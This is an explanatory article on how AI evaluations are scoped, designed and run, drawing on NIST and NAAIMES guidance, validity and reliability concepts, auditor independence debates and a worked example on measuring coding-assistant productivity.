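# The three stages of AI evaluation: deciding what to test, developing test methods and running the tests

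## What an AI evaluation is and what its three stages do

An AI evaluation is a documented judgment of how far an AI system meets stated criteria. Developers evaluate systems before releasing them, companies evaluate them before buying them, and government institutes evaluate them to find out, for example, how much a new model could help a computer criminal. Some laws now rely on the results. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities". Burden, Tešić and colleagues point out in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) that the Act uses the word "evaluation" both for measuring what a model can do and for identifying the risks it poses.

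An AI evaluation that uses a test has three stages: deciding which quality of which system to test, developing a method to measure that quality, and running the test. Different people in different organizations often handle these stages. An error in an early stage limits every later one. For example, if the method measures the wrong thing, running the test carefully will not correct the error.

### Models, agents and systems

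A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. With further training, it answers questions, writes code and follows instructions. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal on its own. It works in a loop, choosing its next step each time, and can use tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a NAAIMES guide for outside evaluators, defines an agent in roughly this way. NAAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

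The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with the tools, instructions, data and safeguards around it. NAAIMES's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) stresses that people use the system. A model and its system can differ greatly in how safe they are. For example, a model may readily give dangerous advice but sit behind a filter that blocks most of it, or it may never leak a secret but run on a badly protected server. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of an organization that checks only the model's security and calls the result "system security", so that its findings leave out the infrastructure, where many of the weaknesses could be. Evaluators therefore need to specify whether they mean the model or the system before they can give a definite answer about whether it is safe.

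### Evaluation, verification, validation and testing

People in the field use these four words loosely, often as if they meant nearly the same thing. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) is an attempt to distinguish their meanings. The table paraphrases its definitions and examples.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The umbrella term: determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria, by a defined and documented method | An organization compares software vendors to find the best one for its needs |
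| Verification | Evaluation against a specification: does the product match what the developer set out to build? | A software provider confirms that its AI system meets the client's specifications |
| Validation | Evaluation against an intended use: does the product do what this user needs? | A company buying an AI system confirms that the system meets its business needs |
| Testing | One method of evaluation: determining a measurable characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure | An evaluator counts how many inputs from a dataset the system answers with the expected response |

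Verification and validation can give opposite answers about the same product. Suppose a hospital orders a program that summarizes patient records in under 200 words. The developer counts the words, finds every summary under the limit, and has verified the system on that point. Then the doctors discover that 200 words leave no room for the list of medications. The system matches its specification exactly and fails validation. As NIST notes, validation requires knowledge of the use case and of the organization, which a developer often lacks. The developer knows the model well but may never see how resellers and end users employ it, while the end user knows what the job requires and has little insight into the model. (Validation should not be confused with validity, a word that turns up constantly in this field. Validation concerns a product. Validity concerns the conclusions that people draw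 from a test.)

Verification and validation are purposes an evaluation can have, whereas testing is one way to carry it out. A test needs a measurable characteristic and a procedure that someone else could repeat. Much of what people want to know about AI does not come in that form, and NIST gives user satisfaction as an example. An evaluator could break user satisfaction down into small metrics and automate the scoring, or could keep the idea whole and survey the users. Keeping it whole tends to be less precise, slower and more expensive, but breaking it down tends to lose detail. For some heavily debated matters, such as ethical behavior, NIST accepts that there may never be an evaluation method that gives a complete answer.

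AI evaluation includes much more than ordinary testing. Burden and colleagues surveyed more than 125 papers and sorted them into six traditions. One is benchmarking, in which every system gets the same test items (single questions or tasks) and is scored by the same rule. Another relies mainly on red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke a system into harmful behavior. A third examines real-world effects, such as whether a language model makes a group of workers more productive.

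None of this vocabulary is settled. In late July 2026 NIST still listed its proposed testing standard as a draft outline. A week later it invited comments on how a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), should define the same four terms. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviewed 52 studies of recommended practice, found that "evaluation" could mean anything from a narrow protocol for measuring performance to an assessment of risks to society. NAAIMES uses the word for a set of tasks that an evaluator gives to a model, and acknowledges that many others would call that a benchmark. Anyone who reads that a model "passed its safety evaluations" therefore has to find out which meaning the writer intended.

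### What each stage takes in and hands on

The first stage starts with a decision, such as whether a city should use a chatbot for its public services. Suppose the city worries that the chatbot might insult residents. The evaluation objective is the question that would inform the decision, in this case how much the chatbot demeans people. Nobody can measure that yet, because "demean" can mean many things and people disagree about what it means. The first stage has to define the quality well enough for someone else to build a test of it.

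Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, work through nearly the same case. They begin by choosing social groups, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Next they adopt a general definition of demeaning text, which is still too vague to apply. They then draw on research in sociolinguistics and social psychology to list patterns that a reader can recognise, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. They define the amount of demeaning text in an output as the total number of times these patterns occur in it. Wallach and colleagues want all this done before anyone writes code or hires people to label text, because people who know nothing about machine learning can argue over a written definition. Someone with a disability might object that the list omits a familiar pattern,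 calling disabled people "inspirational". That omission would be much harder for them to find if the definition existed only as software and scoring rules.

From this definition the second stage produces a protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. In the example, somebody has to choose who will count the patterns. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know the experience, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. The developers of the method then write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, try them out on a small scale, and fix how the counts add up. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) sorts the contents of a protocol into four groups:

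- the task set, which is the items and whatever data they rely on
- the metrics, including scoring rules and the threshold for an acceptable result
- the run configuration, meaning the version of the model, its prompts and tools, its budget and the point at which a run stops
- the analysis plan, which covers repeated trials, comparisons and the treatment of uncertainty and failures.

Small choices in developing a test can change which quality it measures. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an arithmetic test in which a model multiplies 1,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. It suggests two scores, accuracy (the share of exactly correct answers) and mean error (the average distance between the model's answer and the right one). A model that misses every product by 1 has an accuracy of 0% and a mean error of 1. A model that gets 990 products right and misses the other ten by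 100,000 each has an accuracy of 99% and a mean error of 1,000. Which model is better depends on whether the person asking needs exact answers or close ones, which is a question for the first stage. If it was left open there, whoever writes the scoring rule will decide it, perhaps without noticing.

In the third stage, evaluators apply the protocol to a particular system. They collect the system's outputs, a grader (a person, a program or another language model) scores them, and the evaluators report the scores with a statement of their uncertainty and a record of what happened. The border between the second and third stages is not sharp. Wallach and colleagues treat sampling outputs as part of applying the method, while NAAIMES counts choosing items as part of the protocol. The results go back to the person who had to make the decision, who then has to interpret them.

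### Constructs, validity and reliability

How to interpret an evaluation's results depends on which kind of quality evaluators chose to test in the first stage. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A criterion is something an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning or trustworthiness, so evaluators have to infer it from behavior. To test a construct, someone must translate it into tasks and a scoring rule, which is called operationalization. This is the step where a test most easily ends up measuring something other than the quality it is named after.

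Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its developers say it measures. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions. Measurement reliability is the consistency of results when someone repeats the same measurement. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) lists several forms of it: agreement among the items within a test, between two equivalent versions of the test, and among the people who score it. Measurement reliability is separate from the reliability of the AI system. If a system fails half the time and scores about 50% every time someone tests it, the measurement is reliable even though the system is not.

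A driving test can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a licensing office examines only parking. Each candidate reverses between two cones in an empty lot, and the examiner measures the distance to the curb with a tape. The test is reliable because any two examiners will agree on the score, and a candidate who comes back the next day will probably get much the same one. But it is nearly worthless as a test of driving, since the candidate never meets another car. Someone who has practiced for a week in that lot will also beat an equally good driver who has not. Psychometrics, the science of testing people, has names for both faults, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains. Construct under-representation means that a test leaves out part of the quality it is meant to measure, and construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something other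 than that quality.

External validity would still be a concern if the office moved the exam onto real roads. A test always given on dry weekday mornings may accurately measure how people drive in those conditions but predict little about how they drive on an icy night.

The same problem arises with automated cars. Their makers report crashes and "disengagements", which occur when the automated system stops driving or a human takes over. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a company can count these events accurately without measuring safety. A low count could result from a safer car, easier roads, or safety drivers who are slow to step in. Until someone establishes how the count relates to safety, we can't tell which car is safer by comparing two companies' totals.

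The parking test is still a good test of parking. On the prevailing view in psychometrics, validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score rather than to the test itself, so the same score can support a modest claim but not a more ambitious one. Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Suppose a system answers 15 of 20 such problems correctly. It takes a fairly small inference to claim from this 75% score that the system can also solve textbook problems in linear algebra. The claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert requires a much larger inference and more evidence, of kinds that the 20 problems cannot supply.

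It is hard to specify exactly what a test of a generative AI system should measure. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this difficulty to developers deliberately building these systems for an open-ended range of uses. According to *Design*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, a construct (the quality a test is meant to measure), such as mathematical capability, is always broader than any set of tasks an evaluator can pose. Many evaluators also never state the construct precisely, as Keller, Steed and Bergman of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observe in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. A team can therefore write good test items, run them many times without error, report the uncertainty honestly, and still be unable to say what its score measures.

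## How official guidance divides the stages and who carries them out

Official guides to AI evaluation divide the stages differently. One framework groups developing the method with choosing what to test, another groups part of it with running the test, and not every framework includes interpreting the result. These frameworks are voluntary, but an organization new to evaluation will probably do the steps in the guide it follows and skip the rest, so the way a guide divides the work can affect which steps are done.

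### Where the frameworks draw the lines

NIST has drafted two frameworks, one narrow and one broad. It announced the narrow one, AI 800-2, in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers only automated benchmark evaluations, in which software scores the answers without a person judging each one. It is mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, use or test AI systems. It has three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.

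Someone who selects an existing benchmark uses a method that another team developed, perhaps years earlier and for a different purpose, so most of the second stage is already done. NIST accepts that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, but suggests that they may be especially useful when an organization is short of time, expertise or resources. It also asked readers which practices in the draft are established and which are only emerging.

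The broad framework is the TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026, numbered AI 200-2. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) It applies to any kind of AI system, from a simple statistical model to an agent, and it contains no standard list of tests, because NIST thinks that the uses of AI vary too much for one. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages:

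1. **Articulate and organize:** the organization states what it wants to know and arranges the evaluation around that.
2. **Define and construct:** it works out what to measure and how, and puts the assessment together.
3. **Apply and measure:** it carries the assessment out.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate:** it interprets the results so that they can inform a decision.

The second stage produces an assessment called a TEVV-Athlon, presumably after the decathlon. The AI system goes through a set of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, and the Blocks relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. An earlier NIST pilot, ARIA 0.1, is a partial example of this in practice. It combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing in one assessment (NIST, 2025). The tests produced both expert annotators' judgments and the impressions of people who had tried the systems. NIST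 merged these in "measurement trees", which summarize many separate findings as indicators of a system's broader characteristics.

The pilot predates the framework, so the framework's terms fit it only approximately. For the hospital that ordered a program to summarize patient records, one Event might be a week in which doctors use the program on real cases, and another might be a session in which people try to make it invent a diagnosis. A questionnaire for the doctors might be a Tool. All of these could supply data for a Block on a topic such as omitted medications, which bears on whether the program is safe to use on a ward.

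Neither draft appears to have a final version yet. Comments on AI 800-2 closed in March 2026 and comments on the TEVV-Athlon in October.

NAAIMES finished its own guide in July 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents the guide as a complement to AI 800-2 for third-party evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor the buyer. One of the guide's two working parts covers objectives and the selection of existing tests. The other covers running the tests, which in this guide includes designing the protocol as well as elicitation (adjusting prompts and settings until the model shows the relevant level of ability), code, logs and debugging.

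The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents and several other kinds of evaluation. These are large omissions in a guide for newcomers, and NAAIMES expects automated evaluations to be among the first that new third-party evaluators run. An evaluator who follows the guide will survey the public benchmarks, choose one, run it carefully and get a score. The benchmark's developers will have decided how to turn the quality being tested into questions, and somebody else will have to interpret the score.

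NAAIMES addresses the first of these gaps by asking evaluators to record what each benchmark claims to measure, read through test items by hand where they can, and explain how the benchmark relates to their objective. It only partly addresses the second, through shorter posts by its members. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first which decision their work will inform and which results would change that decision, according to AISI. Canada's contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, argues that a report should contain enough for readers to understand a result and use it responsibly. Evaluators may still withhold dangerous material, such as test data on chemical weapons.

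Another of the guide's exclusions is the uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than with, for example, an internet search. NIST published draft guidance on these in November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until February 22. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'* that federal agencies now have to use this term for AI.)

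A fifth scheme, from researchers rather than governments, appears in *Evaluation Cards*, which extracted 730 recommendations from its 52 studies and sorted them into five categories. "Design" includes goals, constructs, validity and the writing of test items. "Before execution" includes the protocol, scoring, pilot runs and checks for contamination (test items or their answers in the model's training data). The last three are "execution", "lifecycle", which covers access to the data and later maintenance of the test, and "reporting and publication". The scheme is meant to specify what evaluators should write down, so it covers records at length and leaves most of the interpretation to the reader.

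The table shows where each framework puts the three stages of this reference, with interpretation as a fourth column.

| Framework | Deciding what to test | Developing the method | Running the test | Interpreting the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Part 1 | Selection of benchmarks in part 1, implementation in part 2 | Part 2 | Part 3, with reporting |
| NIST TEVV-Athlon | Objectives in stage 1, what to measure in stage 2 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
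| NAAIMES guide | Part 1 | Selection of tests in part 1, protocol in part 2, no building of new tests | Part 2 | Left out |
| *Evaluation Cards* | Category 1 | Test items in category 1, protocol and scoring in category 2 | Category 3 | Reporting only, in category 5 |

The second column of stages varies most, which matters because different people take part in each stage. Managers, lawyers and subject specialists can help discuss objectives, but usually only engineers are involved in writing the evaluation code. If a framework assigns a choice to the running stage, engineers will probably make it.

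NAAIMES gives the example of a program that screens job applicants. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants are strong. One program passes 19 of them, along with 21 unsuitable applicants. Another passes only ten people, all of them strong, and misses the other ten strong applicants. Which is better depends on what the employer wants. NAAIMES sensibly makes this choice part of setting the objectives, where the employer can make it. But it makes the design of scoring rules part of running the test. Designing a rule for scoring written answers can involve the same sort of choice, such as how much to penalize an otherwise helpful reply for leaving out a warning, and that choice may be made without the employer's knowledge.

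### Who does the work

Developers test their own models, and nobody else has checked many of the published scores. *Evaluation Cards* gathered about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

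Among results that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers had filled in none of the basic fields needed to reproduce the score, such as the model's settings and the wording of the prompt. The outsiders had filled in 16.6% of them. These figures cover public reports, and developers may well keep fuller records internally. But an outside reader usually can't tell whether two scores differ because of the models or because of how someone ran the test.

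The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. According to NAAIMES, the code's chapter on safety and security requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, reproducibility (someone else who repeats the evaluation gets a consistent result) and internal validity (the result reflects what the model did in the test, not a flaw in the method).

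The public record in *Evaluation Cards* suggests that reproducibility is already a demanding requirement. The list has no separate entry for construct validity. A developer could try to cover it under one of the other headings, since a test that measures the wrong quality will seldom predict much about real use. But a carefully run multiple-choice test might satisfy a narrow reading of all three requirements while measuring far less than its name implies.

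Government institutes write guidance and also run tests. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models on data that only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), making it much harder for developers to train a model on the test items. Participation is voluntary, and anyone may submit a model that can connect to NIST's system (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). The program is to grow in four phases, starting with a limited number of models and tasks. NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results because they will rest on few datasets.

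In this program one public body chooses the tasks, holds the data and runs the test, which keeps the stages together. The White House, by contrast, had still not published its voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which qualities the government wants to test for or whether its methods would measure them.

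Standards bodies are the furthest removed from any particular test, since they write the definitions and procedures that others apply. NIST tries to speed up their work with "zero drafts", early texts that a standards organization can adopt as a starting point and that NIST expects it to revise. One of these is NIST's planned standard on AI testing, intended as an overall framework that would fit with existing and future standards from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organizations. A formal standard would give evaluators common terms, but standards are slow to develop, and developers release new models every few months.

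The last group is outside evaluators, mostly small organizations that test models by agreement with the developer. Their role is about to grow under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that a group of AI companies signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that, following the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. It also reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

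This order is odd because an auditor normally compares a company's practice with a standard, and here companies can sign contracts with auditors before the minimum standards exist. The auditors may usefully spend the month learning how each company works. But if they need to report anything in that time, they and the company will have to agree on the criteria themselves.

### Access and evidence

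The accord followed a rapid change in what companies were offering. In September 2026 several heads of AI companies called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this might help. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, thinks this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally. It cites a recent incident that arose much earlier in a model's development and involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

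Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and testing the model alone won't reveal gaps in that monitoring. The distinction between a model and a system applies here too, with the company's staff and rules counted as part of the system. Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome because it is working to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument doesn't depend on who does the job.

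So far the companies have delivered less than they first offered. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice of assessors but finds that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

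Full access would not be enough, according to the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings. The three stages help explain why, since access mostly helps with running a test. Suppose an embedded evaluator can read every log of an AI agent at work and wants to know whether the agent is trustworthy. Someone still has to say what trustworthy behavior would look like in a log and develop a way of counting it that two readers would apply alike. Without that, the evaluator can only form an impression from the logs.

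*How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop whose participants concluded that many existing evaluation practices suit AI agents badly, because agents act over long periods and pursue open-ended goals. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that external evaluators need privacy as much as developers do. A developer who can watch an evaluator's queries could learn the test items and train the next model on them, after which a high score would mean little.

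Access still matters, because an evaluator with an excellent definition of trustworthy behavior cannot apply it without logs. Working inside a company may also be the quickest way to find out which qualities need defining, since many important failures will be ones that nobody outside had thought of. And people will have to make decisions about AI before better methods exist. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, argues that policymakers are much better off with imperfect evaluations than with no evidence, though he adds that many companies publish too little for anyone to interpret the results. The case against relying on access is strongest when a company presents the mere presence of outsiders as proof of safety.

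### Independence and accreditation

A second difficulty is that outside evaluators need the goodwill of the companies they evaluate. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a forum post, calls them the developers' subordinates, dependent on the companies for access to models. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes terms that would reduce this dependence. Under these terms, evaluators would keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. AI companies would not own or govern them, or do other significant business with them. Each company would also bring in several evaluation organizations and let them say publicly where they disagree.

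The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds gaps in it. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors to an evaluator can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. He imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company under test and offers him a job at four times his salary during the evaluation. The evaluator also worries that the company won't invite him back if his report is harsh. Tighter disclosure rules could catch the job offer, but the hope of future access is harder to address because it exists whenever the company chooses its own evaluator.

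In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that AI companies no longer choose their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from the AI industry to pay for audits, and assign an auditor to each one. An auditor who wrote a critical report would then have no reason to fear losing the next contract. They compare the plan with crash tests, drug approval and the auditing of public companies, which don't rely on the manufacturer's word alone.

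The plan has weaknesses. The fee structure is opt-in, so a developer who expects a bad result might stay out. Garcia and Siegel Singh propose the clearinghouse partly because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. But the government would directly oversee the clearinghouse, so the same influence could affect which firms it accredits and where it sends them. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests a less centralized arrangement, in which companies, governments and private donors would all fund non-profit auditors and no auditor would depend on a single funder. That protects auditors against pressure from any one funder, but if companies still picked their auditors, they would still worry about being invited back.

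Accreditation also requires a standard to judge against. In a crash test, engineers know which forces on the dummy's head and chest to measure and roughly how these relate to injury. There is no such agreement for most of the qualities people want in an AI system. A clearinghouse that set its standards now would have to base them on procedures, such as whether the auditor kept logs and reported uncertainty, and an auditor can follow them all while using a test that measures the wrong thing. Marks, who has spent much of his career on technology risk assessments, has seen organizations become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they had assessed the right risk. He expects auditors and regulators to press for a standard checklist for AI evaluation too. Before relying on any evaluation, he would ask what the organization was trying to learn and why it chose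 those measurements.

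## Deciding what to test

Suppose a software company is considering two AI coding assistants, programs that write and edit code on request. Its managers want to know whether either one would make their programmers more productive. Like "demean" in the earlier chatbot example, "productive" can mean many things. Before anyone develops a test, the company has to settle six matters:

1. the decision that the result will inform
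2. the object of the test, which could be the model, the system, or the system together with its users
3. the quality of interest
4. a definition of that quality, precise enough that someone could count or time it
5. what the definition leaves out
6. the result that would change the decision.

A team in a hurry will be tempted to go straight from the third item to a search for a benchmark.

### The decision and the object

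The decision comes first because it determines what the test has to compare. If the company has already decided to buy one of the two assistants, it needs to compare them. If it might buy neither, it also needs to know how its programmers perform without one. If it has signed a contract that it won't cancel whatever the result, a test can't inform the purchase, though it might still help with training staff.

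Evaluators need to specify the system they are testing in more detail than its product name. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's "identity conditions", such as its version and whether someone has fine-tuned it, from its "operational context", such as its settings, its tools and how much computing power it may use. For a company's coding assistant, the context includes whether it can read all the company's code or only the file on the screen. If the vendor replaces the underlying model a month after the test, the results describe a version that the company no longer uses.

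Productivity is a property of programmers, not of the model or the system, so an evaluation of it has to test the system together with its users. An evaluator can test other qualities without users, such as whether an assistant's code contains known security flaws.

The same fault can also look different from one object to another. NAAIMES gives the example of systems making up information. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent that can act on its own might pay out the wrong refund.

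Researchers have mostly tested the parts of AI systems that are easiest to reach. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues collected 791 measures of ethical principles such as fairness and privacy from 257 academic articles. About 57% of the measures applied to the model, 43% to its output and 25% to the interaction between users and output (some measures counted more than once). Few covered a full system. Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced. Their search ended in early 2024, so newer work may do better.

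### Four levels between an idea and a number

After settling the decision and the object, the company still has to turn "productivity" into something a person or program can measure. Wallach and colleagues divide this process into four levels, which they adapt from Adcock and Collier's 2001 political science framework.

| Level | What it is | Coding assistant example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings that people attach to a word | "Productivity": speed, output, quality, less drudgery |
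| Systematized concept | An explicit definition that connects the concept to things people can observe | Average working time from receiving a task to finishing it |
| Measurement instrument | The procedures and materials that produce the numbers | A list of tasks, timing software, a rule about breaks, a formula for the average |
| Measurements | The numbers themselves | 3.0 hours |

Moving from the first level to the second is called systematization, and moving from the second to the third is called operationalization. Evaluators then apply the instrument to get measurements and examine whether they are valid.

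The levels help people work out what they disagree about. A programmer who complains that the timer kept running through lunch is disputing the instrument, and a better timer will satisfy them. It won't satisfy a programmer who objects that timing tasks ignores the mess an assistant leaves behind, because that objection is to the definition.

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go directly from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known benchmarks of stereotyping, used broad definitions of a stereotype and relied on crowdworkers to apply them. The definitions didn't specify, for example, whether a factually true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype, so each worker had to decide. Workers may have decided differently, in which case the benchmark's score mixes several definitions in unknown proportions.

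Going straight to writing code can also hide choices that have legal consequences. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which raises privacy and copyright questions. To measure how often this happens, a team has to decide how long a passage must be to count, such as 30 or 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), and whether a translation counts. It also has to decide whether to include everything the model might reproduce in any use or only what an attacker could extract efficiently. A team that starts with the code will still make these choices, but they will be values in a script that lawyers are unlikely to read. Two teams could then report very different rates for the same model without either having made a mistake.

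A related error is to confuse a quality with the number used to measure it. Carro and colleagues warn that evaluators who do this can no longer ask whether the number is appropriate. If "productivity" means "changes accepted per week" to everyone in the company, nobody will notice when programmers start splitting their work into smaller changes. Automation adds to the problem, because a team that has decided to score with software will favor qualities that software can score.

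### Writing the definition

The NAAIMES guide recommends that evaluators write a precise, operational definition of a construct, state its scope and what it excludes, and find out whether the construct has components that need separate measurement.

The third step is easy to underrate. A programmer who uses an assistant spends time describing the task, waiting, reading the result and correcting it. An assistant could halve the time spent writing code and double the time spent reading it. The total time alone would show little change, although the company could probably reduce the reading time.

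An evaluator who splits a construct into components must then choose how to recombine them. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example for the measurement trees that NIST used in its ARIA pilot, with four data points of 1, 3, 2 and 2. If the evaluator pairs them in that order, averages each pair and then averages the results, the value at the top of the tree is 2. Taking the maximum at each step gives 3. If the 1 has its own branch and the other three points share another, averaging gives about 1.7. A tree makes these choices visible, but someone who knows the subject still has to make them.

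Two proposals from 2026 describe how an organization might arrive at a definition. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose that a team start by interviewing the people the system will affect, reading internal documents and studying how the work gets done. The team then writes a "Context Brief" that records who is involved, where decisions occur, how the system might affect them and what is still unknown. The brief also links each concern people raised to a construct and to observable signs of it.

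Their example is an imaginary rail operator that wants software to rank applicants for jobs as operations controllers. Its recruiters work under time pressure and have begun to trust the top-ranked names by default. The brief therefore requires evidence on how often recruiters override the ranking and in which direction, which tests of the software alone could not provide.

One concern in the example is whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework. Holmes and colleagues map this to the construct "productivity". But that term is less specific than the manager's question, so a team that stopped there would have a vaguer idea of what to test than when it started. The brief is useful only if the team goes on to define what counts as rework and over what period. Holmes and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't tried the method in a real deployment in this paper, that many organizations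 lack the skills for it, and that it relies on internal documents that are often incomplete or out of date.

*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) focuses on making a definition checkable. Its method uses one ontology, a machine-readable description of the concepts in a field and how they relate, for the subject and another for the evaluation process. The experts declare an "operational envelope", the range of behavior they will accept, and divide it into requirements. They break each requirement into acceptance criteria that someone can answer with yes, no or "cannot be determined".

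The worked example is a public health chatbot during a measles outbreak. One requirement is that the chatbot must not increase the risk of transmission, which is too vague to check. Two criteria under it are that the chatbot must ask whether a person is vaccinated if it doesn't know, and that it must decline questions about other diseases. If someone asks whether it is safe to take the bus and the chatbot says yes without asking about vaccination, it fails the first criterion, and the evaluators can trace the failure back to the requirement.

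Each criterion has a weight that reflects how serious a failure would be. Coverage is the total weight of the tested criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria. Suppose the vaccination criterion has a weight of 3 and the other two have a weight of 1 each. An evaluator who tests only the vaccination criterion has covered 60%. Hollek and colleagues report coverage separately from performance so that a chatbot doesn't look safe just because it passed the few criteria that evaluators tested.

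Full coverage would mean only that evaluators had tested everything on the list. Coverage could reach 100% even if the experts had forgotten to include advice on staying at home. As a safeguard, an expert must also judge whether the criteria captured the right things, but that is a matter of opinion rather than calculation. Each criterion must also be specific enough to check against a single response, so the method is less suited to qualities such as a coding assistant's effect on a programmer's productivity, which can't be judged from one response.

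### Does a coding assistant make programmers more productive?

The software company could defend at least three definitions of productivity.

**Time per assigned task.** The company gives programmers similar tasks, so that the comparison is fair, and measures how long they take. This definition leaves out whether the code causes problems later, and the tasks may be more clearly defined than ordinary work.

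**Changes accepted per week.** The company counts the code changes that each programmer makes and a colleague approves. This covers real work that somebody has checked, but it doesn't measure the size of each change.

**Defects after 90 days.** The company counts the defects found in the 90 days after it accepts a change. A manager worried about rework might care about this most, because programmers have less time for new code when they are repairing old code. The measure doesn't account for speed, and the result takes three months to arrive.

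The figures in the table are invented.

| | Hours per assigned task | Changes accepted per programmer per week | Defects after 90 days, per 100 accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 4.0 | 7 | 4 |
| Assistant A | 3.0 | 8 | 6 |
| Assistant B | 3.5 | 12 | 5 |

Programmers finish fastest with assistant A, get the most changes accepted with assistant B, and produce the fewest defects with no assistant. All three results could be correct. Assistant A might write long stretches of code that finish the task quickly but contain more hidden defects. Assistant B might encourage programmers to make many small changes, which colleagues approve quickly, so the number of accepted changes rises faster than the amount of finished work.

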